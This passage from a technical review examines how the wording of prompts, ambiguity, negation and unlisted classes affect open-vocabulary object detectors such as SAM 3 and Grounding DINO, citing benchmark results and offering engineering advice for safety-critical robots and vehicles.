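SAM 3's prompt-consistent recall was 0.024. When it found an object with every wording, the boxes were almost identical, with an average IoU of 0.98. The large version of OWLv2 had a prompt-consistent recall of only 0.482, although its mAP stayed between 0.540 and 0.569 for all three prompt forms. A model's mAP can therefore stay nearly constant even when the objects it detects change with the wording.

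A detector can also have low prompt-consistent recall because it misses many objects, even if its detections don't change with the wording. If it finds 60 of 100 objects with each wording, its prompt-consistent recall is 0.6 when it always finds the same 60 and lower otherwise. Agreement between prompts can be high even when the detector misses many objects, because two prompts that both miss an object count as agreeing. An evaluator therefore needs the recall for each wording alongside either measure, and any pass criterion based on these measures needs to include it too.

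### Choosing one person out of several

Some systems need a single target, such as the person a robot should follow. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (Deka, Sethi and Ali, 2026) studied how the prompt affects this choice, using two separate models. DETR, a closed-set detector, boxed every person in a photograph. CLIP then compared each box with a prompt, and the system chose the box with the highest similarity. DETR's boxes don't depend on the prompt, so any change in the chosen box came from CLIP's comparison.

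The 263 photographs had an average of seven candidate boxes each. The system chose different boxes for "a person" and "a human" in 17 per cent of the photographs, and for "a person" and "a pedestrian" in 24 per cent. Across all six prompts, it chose an average of 2.11 different boxes per photograph, but that average is a poor measure of the effect of equivalent wording because the six prompts included "a woman" and "a boy with a hat".

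When equivalent wordings lead the system to choose different objects, the choices can both be correct. In a photograph of seven people, each of them is a correct answer to "a person", but the system has to pick one. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether a car that must detect all seven would miss any. The difference in choice matters more for a robot that is told to "follow the person" and has no other way to tell who is meant.

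Deka and colleagues also asked whether the similarity of two prompts' text vectors predicts how often they lead to the same box. Similarity explained about a third of the variation in agreement among 15 pairs of prompts. "A person" and "a human" had a cosine similarity of 0.94 but still led to different boxes on one photograph in six. When two candidate boxes have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the text vector can reverse their order. Engineers therefore have to test a new wording on images, because close text vectors don't show that it is safe.

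### Averaging and voting

Combining the results from several wordings might reduce the effect of a bad prompt. The simplest method averages the scores. Deka and colleagues argue that this favours boxes that fit every prompt moderately well. Suppose one box has similarities of 0.30 and 0.22 with two prompts and another has 0.27 with both. The averages are 0.26 and 0.27, so the second box wins, even if the first is the better detection and one prompt describes it poorly. They show photographs in which averaging moved the choice from a person to a less suitable region. They did not score accuracy over the whole set, and some of their prompts describe different people, so these examples justify caution about averaging but not much more.

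Thakur and Singhal compared four ways of combining a detector's results for different wordings. One of them, Prompt Consensus, works like a vote. It runs each prompt separately and groups boxes that overlap. Each group then gets the score

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}m + \tfrac{1}{2}u$$

where $m$ is the mean confidence of the boxes in the group and $u$ is the share of prompts that found it. With the two prompts "person" and "human", the person at the food truck has a mean confidence of 0.143 and support from both prompts, which makes the score 0.57. A box that only one prompt found, with a confidence of 0.40, would score 0.45 and rank lower. The old threshold of 0.10 means nothing on this new scale.

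Voting improved on the average single wording in six of eight combinations of detector and dataset. The less stable detectors gained the most, with Grounding DINO improving by 5.0 points on LVIS and OWL-ViT by 4.4 on COCO. Voting made OWLv2 worse on LVIS by 2.4 points.

The average wording is an easy standard to beat, since no engineer would choose a prompt at random. The supplement to LexiDet-OVD also gives AP for the plain class name, which changes the picture:

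| Detector | COCO: average wording | COCO: voting | COCO: class name | LVIS: average wording | LVIS: voting | LVIS: class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 75.2 | 78.2 | 83.3 | 51.6 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 67.0 | 62.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 39.5 |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 72.3 |
| YOLO-World | 75.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 53.4 |

For every detector except OWL-ViT, the plain class name beat voting and the other three methods on both datasets. On COCO, Grounding DINO's AP with the class name was within a point of what it would reach with the best wording for each class, chosen using the test labels. OWL-ViT gained from voting, but on LVIS it did slightly better still with "a photo of a" before the name, which takes one prompt instead of four.

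Voting also takes more computation. Thakur and Singhal ran the detector once per prompt, so four wordings took about four times as much. A late-fusion model could avoid most of that by reusing its image vectors, but Grounding DINO could not. The system's designer also has to decide how many votes are enough. If one wording out of several suffices, the system accepts all 176 of OWL-ViT's wording-dependent false detections in the trial on absent classes. If every wording must agree, it rejects all 176 but also drops any real pedestrian that a single wording misses.

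Putting the synonyms into one prompt takes less computation, but it seems to make Grounding DINO less accurate. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested this on images from drones, aircraft and satellites, giving the model the names of the objects in each image. Adding synonyms lowered F1 from 5.9 to 5.0 per cent. Some of the added words were too broad, such as "boat" for a class that covers only commercial ships, and the synonyms also split the model's attention. Adding "Aerial view of" to each name lowered F1 from 7.4 to 4.5 per cent, with far fewer false boxes but also fewer correct ones. The threshold stayed the same, so the prefix may simply have lowered all the scores. F1 was already too low for the detector to be usable without either change.

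### Fixing one tested wording

If combining prompts helps so little, the engineer can choose one wording, test it and forbid changes. The results for plain class names favour this approach, but benchmarks overstate how well it works, because COCO's class names are everyday words that detectors often see in training. On a building site or in a factory, someone has to choose the class names.

Standards are a poor source of prompts, though a safety engineer would naturally look there. Madaschi, Taherian and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–Language Models in Construction*, prompted Grounding DINO with different wordings for 48 kinds of object found in buildings and on construction sites. The F1 score was 0.561 for everyday names, 0.555 for synonyms, 0.483 for technical terms from standards, 0.454 for the plurals of those terms, and 0.314 for definitions. For a construction barrier, for example,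 the technical term was "impact barrier", and the definition began "Energy-absorbing device installed in front of a rigid object".

There were only three images per object, and some of the pairs are not equivalent, since a "ducted air-conditioner" is narrower than an "air conditioner". Even so, the drop for definitions is large. An engineer can keep the standard's definition in the written requirements, but should give the detector an everyday name and test whether the name and the definition pick out the same objects.

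Testing only shows which wording scores best on the test images. *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (2026) tried five phrasings per class with SAM 3 on 13 sets of images. On everyday subjects, a phrasing picked at random kept 62 to 75 per cent of the best one's F1. On scientific images it kept only 20 to 48 per cent. In one set of microscope images, "nucleus" had an F1 of 0.003 and "bright spots" 0.742. *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation* (2026) also found that SAM 3 does not recognize "nucleus". But "bright spots" does not mean "nucleus", and a detector given that prompt would presumably also detect bright specks of dirt. Similarly, a wording for "pedestrian" might score well because everyone in the test images wears a bright jacket.

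A fixed wording must also stay exactly as tested, including whether nouns are singular or plural. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) found that small edits to some class names could noticeably lower the performance of SegEarth-OV3, a method built on SAM 3 that relies on class names rewritten by hand. The paper's own method, ConceptBank, expands each class name into several candidate concepts. It scored higher than both SegEarth-OV3 and plain SAM 3 on eight sets of everyday images.

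### Training the wording away

A developer can also change the text vectors or the model. A learned prompt replaces the words with numbers that training adjusts to fit labelled examples. This leaves no wording to change by accident, but a person can no longer read what the prompt means, and the developer needs labelled images again.

A lighter change is to keep the words and add information to their vectors, which SHiNe does using a hierarchy of related terms. Thakur and Singhal tested SHiNe on Detic, an older open-vocabulary detector, and found that it narrowed the gap between four wordings from 8.3 points to 6.7. The improvement came from the eight classes whose vectors SHiNe had enriched. Accuracy with the standard class names did not measurably change.

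Retraining the model can bring much larger gains. According to the study of "bright spots", fine-tuning SAM 3 on ten examples per class raised its AP from 15.2 to 36.5 on RF100-VL, a benchmark that covers many specialized fields. But fine-tuning creates a new model for each application, and results from the old model no longer apply.

Training on many wordings may be the most direct remedy. *Adapting Open-Weight MLLMs to Generate Point Prompts for Electron Microscopy Segmentation* (2026) trained a multimodal language model to mark mitochondria, using 35 different instructions. The system's AP was 0.736 with the standard instruction and averaged 0.732 over five instructions that were not in the training set. This result fits the guess about OWLv2's captions. But the study covered only one kind of object in one kind of image, and a detector for street scenes would need training on many wordings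 for every object name in its vocabulary.

### Prompts in other languages

All the detection tests above used English prompts. A translated prompt should be equivalent to the original, and translation may be the most common kind of rewording for a robot sold in several countries. The evidence on translated prompts comes mostly from related tasks, and it is not encouraging.

In *PaMuk-Bench*, Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) translated 10,200 English prompts into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. They tested models on tasks such as captioning images and finding images that match a text. Without further training, the models generally did much worse outside English, including those originally trained on several languages. Fine-tuning on the translated prompts removed most of the difference.

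The effect can be severe in robots that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) translated the instructions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, into nine languages. In one group of tasks, the scene stays the same and only the goal changes, so the robot has to understand the instruction. One model's success rate on these tasks fell from 97.9 per cent in English to 15.2 per cent in French and 9.8 per cent in Chinese. In another group, where the objects differ from task to task, the same model still succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time in French, perhaps because it could infer the task from the scene. A model can pass a test of this kind without understanding the instruction at all.

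*Beyond English* (2026) found that such differences follow the languages of the vision-language model underlying the robot's software. Some robots did about as badly with a non-English instruction as with none. Grounding DINO's and CLIP's text encoders also learned mainly from English, so developers should expect similar trouble with detectors until they have tested them. If the vocabulary is fixed, they can avoid the problem by keeping the tested English prompts inside the system and translating only the labels users see.

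## Ambiguous words, attributes and negation

After choosing the wording of a prompt, an engineer still has to decide which objects it covers. A robot that looks for a "crane" near a harbour may report a machine or a wading bird, since both fit the prompt. With a longer prompt such as "worker without a helmet", the detector may not apply the condition "without a helmet".

### What a word leaves open

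When a word in the prompt has several senses, adding another word usually makes the intended one clear. For example, "tower crane" rules out the bird. Other kinds of ambiguity are harder to notice.

The word "large" in "large debris" is vague, since a brick is large for a delivery robot but small for a lorry. Carion and colleagues list "large" next to "cozy" among subjective descriptors. When they prepared video data for SAM 3, their annotators checked each phrase for size words that might be unclear. An engineer can avoid the problem by using the prompt "debris" and measuring the height of each detected object with lidar.

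"Vehicle" is a broad term that covers cars and buses, and perhaps bicycles and mobility scooters. For part of SAM 3's training data, the developers linked class names to Wikidata, a public database in which volunteers arrange concepts in a hierarchy. If an image had labels for both "canoe" and "boat", the developers made sure that every canoe also counted as a boat. Whether SAM 3 treats a mobility scooter as a vehicle may therefore depend partly on the scooter's place in Wikidata's hierarchy.

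The word "cyclist" doesn't specify whether the box should include the bicycle. Suppose that, seen from the side, a box around the rider is 70 pixels wide and 150 high, and a box around rider and bicycle is 170 by 180. The first box lies inside the second, so their IoU is 10,500 divided by 30,600, or 0.34. If the human labels include the bicycle, an evaluator who requires an IoU of 0.5 will count a perfect box around the rider as both a miss and a false detection. A planner that relied on the smaller box would leave too little room for the wheels.

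It can be unclear whether a poster, mannequin or reflection counts as the object it depicts. Carion and colleagues don't include depictions in their list of ambiguities, although billboards caused problems for Deniz and Koçyiğit's prompt "person". Whether a depiction should count depends on what the machine does with the detection. A car can ignore a pedestrian on a poster, but it should steer around a mannequin lying in the lane. Another car reflected in a convex mirror at a blind junction is real and may matter a great deal, but it isn't at the location marked by the detection box.

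### How SAM 3's developers handled ambiguity

Carion and colleagues limited prompts to simple noun phrases and let annotators reject a phrase if it didn't pick out a set of objects, such as "blue", or if they still couldn't judge it after looking it up. For the Gold test set, three annotators independently marked the objects for each phrase. They sometimes disagreed about how many objects there were, or whether a car was a "Jeep".

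Conflicting labels also affect training. If half the labels for "cyclist" include the bicycle and half leave it out, a model minimizes its training error by returning both versions, each with about 50 per cent confidence. The developers observed this as several overlapping answers for one object.

The developers therefore added an "ambiguity head" with two small networks called experts. On each training example, only the expert with the lower error learns, so the two specialize in different readings. A classifier then predicts which expert is more likely to be right. This reduced overlapping instances by only 15 per cent. The developers measured overlap by dividing the shared area by the area of the smaller object. The two cyclist boxes would score 1 on this measure, whereas their IoU of 0.34 makes them look like separate objects.

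The classifier favours whichever reading its training makes more likely. An engineer who needs the wider box for "cyclist" has no setting for that.

### What human disagreement means for a pass mark

The main score on Gold is the product of two measures. The first is a correlation that shows how well the model decides whether the named thing is in the image. It is 1 if every decision is right and about 0 if the model guesses. The second is an F1 score for the outlines of the objects, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The last two rows of the table cover only the phrases that three people annotated.

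| Who is scored, and how | Presence | Outlines (F1) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3, best match | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| Humans, best match | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| Humans, best match, three annotators | 0.99 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Humans, random pair, three annotators | 0.87 | 63.4 | 55.5 |

"Best match" means that the evaluator compares the model's output with all three annotations and keeps the most favourable result. For humans, the evaluator keeps the two annotations that agree best. If the evaluator picks two annotators at random instead, the human score falls from 76.2 to 55.5, so trained people would pass a threshold of 70 with best-match scoring but fail it with random pairing. SAM 3's score of 54.1 uses best-match scoring, so it is not directly comparable with the human score of 55.5.

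Some of this disagreement concerns only the exact edges of objects, which matter a lot at an IoU threshold of 0.95. The fall in the presence measure from 0.99 to 0.87 is more worrying for a safety engineer, because it means trained people disagreed about whether the object was there. If the labels for a safety test contain that much disagreement, a very high pass mark mostly tests whether the detector agrees with one particular annotator. It makes more sense to write down a rule for the doubtful cases, relabel the images and measure human agreement before choosing the pass mark.

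Best-match scoring is fair for a general tool, since both readings of "cyclist" are normal English, but it is too lenient when only one reading is safe. If two annotators include the bicycle and the third leaves it out, a model that boxes only the rider can get full marks. The evaluator chooses the best match separately for each image, so the model can also switch between readings without losing marks. A safety test should score every image against the one reading that the requirement specifies.

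### Attributes, relations and states

One part of Gold tests attributes by swapping words, so that "pink rose" becomes "red rose" or "pink flamingo". Humans scored 80.2 on this part and SAM 3 scored 54.9. Compared with its results on Gold as a whole, SAM 3 was better at outlining objects, with an F1 of 72.0, but worse at deciding whether the described thing was present, with a score of 0.76. On a road, the equivalent error would be drawing a box around a green traffic light when the prompt is "red traffic light".

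FG-OVD, an older benchmark, tests the same ability by pairing the correct description of an object with up to ten wrong ones that differ only in attribute words, such as those for colour or material. Recent papers that use it disagree about why detectors do badly. According to *DSAA* (2026), the category word dominates and the detector neglects the attributes. *GUIDED* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem, giving an example in which a detector prompted with "a dog with a head" boxed only the head.

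A detector given the prompt "worker with a ladder" may return every worker, only the worker with the ladder, or just the ladder. It has to get the object and its attributes from the same encoded phrase, and nothing fixes how much each word counts, so an engineer can't know which result to expect without testing.

Some conditions also need more than one image to check, because a single frame often can't show whether a car is parked or waiting to pull out. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (Xiang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) added labels for motion, spatial relations and interactions to 84,384 objects in nuScenes. Its detector combines features from several moments to recognize motion, and examines pairs of nearby objects to recognize relations such as "person behind car".

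Affordances (what someone could do with an object) are harder still for a detector built around nouns. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models on requests about functions, physical behaviour and safety, among other things. On the hand-labelled images, SAM 3 had an overlap score of 35.4 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent for a model trained on such requests.

SAM 3 sometimes finds the right region for a descriptive phrase and then discards it. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that SAM 3 accepted the prompt "glass" on 93 per cent of the images in one test set, but accepted "see-through object" on only 1 per cent. The part of the model that labels individual pixels located the glass almost equally well for both prompts, with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.84. SAM 3 also scores whether the phrase applies anywhere in the image, and a low score removed the detections. In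 all 18 pairs of nouns and phrases that the researchers scored, SAM 3 accepted the plain noun more often. The prompt for a robot that must not walk into glass doors should therefore be "glass door" rather than a description of what makes glass dangerous.

### Why similarity handles "without" badly

Captions usually describe what a picture shows, so training data contains few examples of negation. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, put the share of negation words in LAION-400M at about 0.08 per cent. They also found that detectors give words such as "not" very little attention. The word "helmet", by contrast, appears in many captions, nearly always with a picture of a helmet.

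Suppose the first number in a vector stands for "worker" and the second for "helmet". A worker with a helmet is (1, 1) and a bare-headed worker is (1, 0). If "without" has almost no effect, the prompt "worker without a helmet" might become (1, 0.8). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the worker who has a helmet and 0.78 with the one who doesn't, so the detector ranks the wrong worker first.

If training instead taught the encoder to reverse the sign of the second number, giving (1, −0.8), the similarities would be 0.11 and 0.78, as they should be. Making this work for negation in general is harder. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out conditions for an ideal similarity space. A text and its negation should be less similar than any other pair. "Not a dog" and "not a cat" should be more similar than "dog" and "cat", because many pictures fit both negations. Negating a text by reversing its whole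 vector meets the first condition but fails the second, since reversing two vectors leaves the similarity between them unchanged.

*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) proves the stronger result that no model of CLIP's kind can always give a similarity of exactly 1 when a description fits an image and −1 when it doesn't, if descriptions can contain "and", "or" and "not". A photograph of a car with no bus and a photograph of a bus both fit "car or bus", so both image vectors would have to point in the same direction as that phrase's vector, and therefore in the same direction as each other. "Bus" would then have the same similarity with both photographs, when it should have −1 with the first and 1 with the second.

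A detector only has to score the right regions above the threshold and the wrong ones below it. It can do this without such perfect scores, so the proof doesn't rule out a detector that handles "worker without a helmet" well. The lack of training examples may be the bigger obstacle, and developers can address it.

### Tests of negation

Ordinary AP can hide the problem. OVDEval, an older benchmark, includes pairs of contradictory prompts such as "black dog" and "dog that is not black". If a detector returns the same dog for both, it still gets credit for the correct prompt. A stricter version of AP removes overlapping boxes returned for contradictory prompts, and Kang and colleagues found that it lowered Grounding DINO's score from 54.0 to 36.8. On D³, another older benchmark, Grounding DINO's AP was slightly higher for descriptions that specify the absence of something (22.5) than for other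 descriptions (20.1), even though it often failed to reject descriptions that fitted nothing.

To improve the detector, Kang and colleagues generated 91,110 captions with negations and merged "not" with the word it modifies, giving "not" twice the weight. They retrained less than 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters. The strict score rose to 47.6, and the false positive rate, which measures failures to reject absent objects, fell from 63.2 to 44.1 per cent. The captions seem to matter a good deal, since the same kind of retraining with ordinary captions and no merging lowered the strict score to 31.8.

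In *Mastering Negation*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used groups of opposite descriptions as training data. For each object, a language model wrote true and false statements about its colour, position and state, with and without negation. Training then pushed apart opposites such as "red" and "not red". Accuracy rose by up to 5.7 points on negated prompts and 4.4 on others, which suggests that learning what "not red" excludes also helps a detector with "red". However, each training image had only one labelled object, so none showed two labelled workers of whom only one wore a helmet.

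Test images need that contrast too. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) notes that, in a common test of image search, the excluded thing rarely appears with the wanted one. A method can then do well while almost ignoring the negation. On a building site, a detector that returns every worker will pass a test of "worker without a helmet" if nobody in the test images wears a helmet. *Know-Thy-Not* introduces a harder set of 2,690 pairs with many images that contain the excluded thing. Its makers used OWLv2 to confirm that the objects were visible, so the set may leave out objects that are difficult for detectors.

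Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, looked at whether such errors come from finding objects or from choosing among them. Grounding DINO proposed 300 boxes per image, and a small trained network used a vision-language model's encoding of the request to choose one. When the right object was among the boxes, the network chose wrongly for 21 per cent of ordinary descriptions in one standard test, and for 62 per cent of requests that involved negation, affordances or general knowledge, such as "something to cut paper with". There were only 231 of these harder requests, all built from 25 templates, so the exact figure is uncertain. Nearly five times as much training on ordinary descriptions didn't help with them, and it made three of the more elaborate selectors slightly worse.

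### Example images

An engineer can draw a box around a rider and bicycle to specify that "cyclist" includes both. SAM 3 accepts such a box, called an image exemplar, alone or with text. On COCO images that contained the object, Carion and colleagues measured an AP of 58.8 with text alone, 76.8 with one example box and 78.1 with both.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a moving robot, because the example came from the image being searched and so revealed one of the objects to be found. Dabaja and Celik (2026), in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, used the same method on aerial images. Prompting with one box gave much higher accuracy than text alone, but adding text to the box improved accuracy in some tasks and reduced it in others. They warn against comparing such results with those of models that get only text.

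An example can also be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues note that a box around a Labrador may mean all dogs or only Labradors. Negative examples might settle this, and they also seem a natural way to express "without". To specify workers without helmets, the engineer would show bare-headed workers as positive examples and workers in helmets as negative ones.

Tsai, Lin and Wang (2026) tested this idea in *CASE* with examples from other images, which is closer to what a robot would need. They placed the example images and the new image side by side on one canvas and gave it to SAM 3. With one example image, adding negative examples lowered the mean IoU from 30.6 to 18.6, and from 19.8 to 6.3 for tasks such as finding only red cars. More negative examples made the results worse. Negative examples also suppressed correct detections in the same team's earlier study, *Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation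 Meets SAM3* (2026).

Tsai and colleagues then retrained a small part of SAM 3 to use negatives as exclusions. With one example image, the adapted model's mean IoU rose from 28.5 without negatives to 35.8 with them. In the tasks closest to "worker without a helmet", the model must find members of a category that lack a certain attribute, such as cars that are not red. On these, the adapted model reached only 22.0 with one example image and 26.1 with five.

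### Checking each part separately

Li and colleagues' system, GUIDED, divides the work. A language model separates "small brown dog" into the object and its attributes. The detector looks mainly for "dog", and a version of CLIP then compares each box with the full phrase. The final score combines the detector's score $s_d$ with the attribute score $s_a$:

$$s = s_d^{\alpha} \, s_a^{1-\alpha}$$

The reported margin over earlier methods on FG-OVD is 19.8 per cent. However, a combined score can make a system miss a person because the attribute score is low. If a detector's confidence in a person is 0.8 and the attribute score is 0.05, the combined score with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.2, which falls below a threshold of 0.3. A vehicle should keep the detection of the person and record the attribute separately.

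The second step of GUIDED also relies on similarity with the full phrase, so it would probably still have trouble with "without". For "worker without a helmet", an engineer can prompt for "worker" and "helmet" separately and write a rule that looks for a helmet box at the top of each worker box, so that no model has to process the negation.

The rule changes the consequences of the helmet detector's errors. If the detector misses a helmet, the system raises a false alarm, but if it mistakes a cap for a helmet, the system overlooks a worker at risk. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold is normally the safer choice because the detector then misses fewer objects. Here the engineer should lower the threshold for "worker" but raise it for "helmet", so that the system accepts only clear detections of a helmet. Test results also have to include each combination of errors, since good recall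 for both words doesn't show how often the rule gives the right answer.

### Rewriting and checking with a language model

A multimodal language model can turn a complicated request into simple prompts. Carion and colleagues built a system in which such a model proposes noun phrases to SAM 3, checks the results and tries again until it accepts them. On ReasonSeg, a test of requests that require reasoning, the score ranged from 63.0 with a small version of Qwen2.5-VL to 74.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the language model therefore changes the detector's accuracy, even if SAM 3 stays the same. The repeated attempts take time, so the system is easier to use offline than on a moving vehicle.

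The language model can instead check finished detections. Carion and colleagues trained one model to judge whether the named thing was in the image and another to reject bad outlines. Together, the two models raised SAM 3's score on Gold from 54.0 to 62.3, closing about half the gap to the human score. Ma and colleagues found that asking a vision-language model whether the described object was present worked better than their trained checker on every public test that included absent objects.

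Even current models have difficulty confirming that something is missing. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited photographs to remove an essential part of an object, then asked five models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to list every visible part. The models listed the removed part for 20 to 49 per cent of the images. A helmet isn't part of a worker in the same sense, but nearly everyone on a building site wears one, so a model could make the same mistake. Before relying on a language model to confirm "without a helmet", an engineer should test it on photographs of bare-headed workers among colleagues wearing helmets.

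## Names the detector does not know and objects nobody named

A prompt can fail even when it is a single, unambiguous noun. Suppose the vocabulary of a car's detector contains "pedestrian", "motorcycle" and "rollator". The detector may have learned so little about rollators that the prompt hardly works. It may draw an accurate box around a mobility scooter but label it "motorcycle". It will also fail to report a ladder in the lane, because "ladder" is not in the vocabulary.

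Average precision (AP) covers only the classes on the list. It falls when the detector handles a listed name poorly or a label is wrong, but not when the detector misses a ladder that nobody listed. A good score therefore doesn't show how the car would deal with unlisted objects on the road.

### Names the detector has barely learned

In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for drones that search forests for missing people. A dropped glove or jacket can show rescuers where to look, so an operator may prompt for belongings as well as people. The researchers photographed belongings they had placed in forests and combined the photos with an existing set of images of people in forests.

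With all six names in the prompt, Grounding DINO's AP was 57.8 for "person", 0.84 for "hat" and 0.55 for "gloves". Its recall for gloves, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 76.5 per cent when the evaluator allowed 100 boxes per image and set no confidence threshold. The detector drew boxes around most of the gloves, but it scored so many other things higher for "gloves" that the correct boxes were of little use.

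Fine-tuning on similar images raised Grounding DINO's average AP for the five kinds of belongings from 6.5 to 51.9. Recall rose only from 78.8 to 82.5 per cent, so the training mainly improved the match between names and boxes. Some of the gain probably came from learning the dataset's labelling rule, which counts a hat only if nobody is wearing it. More than 10,000 of the 14,980 test images come from the set that shows people. If a detector boxes a hat on someone's head, it has identified the object correctly, but the evaluation counts a false detection. The scores before fine-tuning therefore understate how well the models recognise hats and gloves.

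### A good box with a neighbouring name

Detectors often find an object but give it a related, wrong name. *OV3D-Bench* (Gladkova, Peri and colleagues, 2026) measures this for seven detectors that estimate three-dimensional boxes from a single camera image. Five of them (OV-3Det, ImOV3D, OVMono3D, DetAny3D and WildDet3D) have an open vocabulary. The other two, Cube R-CNN and OVM3D-Det, have fixed classes, so the researchers cropped each box from the image and used SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, to pick the closest name from the new list of names.

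Three of the seven datasets show streets (KITTI, nuScenes and Argoverse 2), and the other four show rooms (SUN RGB-D, ARKitScenes, Hypersim and ScanNet-200). The datasets' lists range from 6 to 196 names, and the main test used a dataset's full list for every image.

Class-agnostic recall is the share of real objects that a predicted box with any label covers at a three-dimensional IoU of at least 0.15. The benchmark's mAP also requires the right label and averages over IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5. The table gives both, in per cent, for four of the detectors on the street datasets.

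| Detector | KITTI: recall | KITTI: mAP | nuScenes: recall | nuScenes: mAP | Argoverse 2: recall | Argoverse 2: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube R-CNN with SigLIP 2 | 71.6 | 17.6 | 38.9 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 11.1 |
| OVMono3D | 72.9 | 16.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.3 |
| DetAny3D | 64.2 | 19.7 | 28.1 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| WildDet3D | 59.7 | 19.9 | 30.4 | 18.0 | 32.6 | 4.8 |

Long lists of indoor objects widened the gap. On ScanNet-200, with its 196 names, WildDet3D covered 38.9 per cent of the objects but had an mAP of 2.2.

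Gladkova and colleagues conclude that naming objects is now a bigger problem than locating them. The gap between recall and mAP is weak evidence for this by itself. Even a detector that never chose a wrong name would have an mAP below its recall, because mAP also falls when boxes containing no object get high scores or when a few rare classes are detected poorly.

Comparisons at similar recall are more convincing. On Argoverse 2, OVMono3D covered almost as many objects as Cube R-CNN, but its mAP was only a fifth as high. OVM3D-Det on ARKitScenes is an even clearer case. Trained on that dataset, it had a recall of 29.8 per cent and an mAP of 16.6. Training it on a different set of rooms instead lowered its recall only to 27.3 per cent but its mAP to 3.0.

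The wrong names were usually close to the right ones. In one street image, five detectors boxed the same car with an average IoU of 0.58, but labelled it "truck", "truck cab", "railed vehicle" or "large vehicle". The dataset calls it a "regular vehicle", which few people would think to use as a prompt. When the researchers sorted all 267 class names into nine broad groups, only 15 per cent of the confusions crossed between groups. Among well-placed boxes, 97 per cent of vehicles and 97 per cent of people got a name from the right group. The worst outdoor error was labelling 12 per cent of barricades as people.

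Gladkova and colleagues suggest that future scores should penalize confusion between two classes more when their names are further apart in meaning. That would suit a general benchmark better than a safety test. "Tram" and "truck" are close in meaning, but a tram can't steer, so a planner given the label "truck" may predict a movement the tram can't make.

The benchmark also tested the effect of rewording prompts. On 500 KITTI images, WildDet3D's mAP fell from 18.6 with bare class names such as "car" to 5.4 with descriptions such as "a detailed high-resolution photo of a car". WildDet3D builds on SAM 3, which does badly with similar phrases. Cube R-CNN with SigLIP 2 stayed within 1.7 points, since its boxes don't depend on the prompt and the longer wording seldom changed which class name best matched a box.

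Separating the boxes from the names is therefore somewhat appealing, but this version isn't ready for use in a vehicle. It took 224 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, and the similarity scores of correct and false detections overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them.

### Prompting only with what is in the image

Some researchers evaluate a detector using only the classes known to be in each image. This target-aware method leaves out an important kind of error, in which the detector reports a class that is absent from the image. Suppose an image contains three cars and no truck, and the detector labels one car "truck". With the full class list, the evaluator counts a missed car and a false truck. If the list for this image omits "truck", the evaluator counts only the missed car.

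Gladkova and colleagues scored the same predictions with and without the target-aware method. On ScanNet-200, the method raised DetAny3D's mAP from 2.85 to 5.47 and OVMono3D's from 2.44 to 5.29. Both gains were less than three points on very low scores, but single classes can gain much more. On KITTI, DetAny3D's AP for trucks rose from 26.7 to 37.4, while its AP for cars hardly changed. A developer who relied on the higher truck score would underestimate how often the detector reports trucks that aren't there.

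Zhang and colleagues found that shortening the prompt to eight names made Grounding DINO less accurate. They chose the names without regard to what each image contained, so many visible objects had no name in the prompt. Target-aware scoring differs because it keeps every class that is present and removes only the absent ones. On a moving car, no list of the classes present is available, because the detector's job is to find out what is there.

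The choice of classes also matters when the list is the same for every image. DetAny3D had an mAP of 8.8 over the 82 SUN RGB-D classes with objects in the test set, but 38.9 for its ten best classes and zero for its ten worst. A buyer can therefore infer very little about the ten classes it needs from a supplier's result for ten others.

### How a fixed vocabulary closes the detector again

An open-vocabulary detector can in principle look for anything, but a running system has a finite list of prompts. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) showed that these detectors therefore still have the main weakness of closed-set detectors, which is that they often give objects outside the list a name from it. Settings that produced high recall had very low precision, and vice versa.

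*From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes near and far unknown objects. A near unknown resembles something on the list and tends to be labelled as that thing, while a far unknown resembles nothing on the list and tends to get no box. The sigmoid used earlier, with its invented scale of 100 and shift of 0.27, shows why. If a mobility scooter has a similarity of 0.28 with "motorcycle", it scores 0.73 and the detector reports a motorcycle. If a ladder's closest match is "barrier", with a similarity of 0.22, it scores 0.007 and the detector reports nothing. With a threshold low enough to keep the ladder, the detector would report it as a barrier and would also report a great many other things.

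Near unknowns are common in ordinary pictures. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the large Grounding DINO with eight COCO classes, it labeled 52% of objects from the other classes as one of the eight. LLMDet did the same for 58%. The test kept every box that scored above 0.05, so a higher threshold would remove some of these errors.

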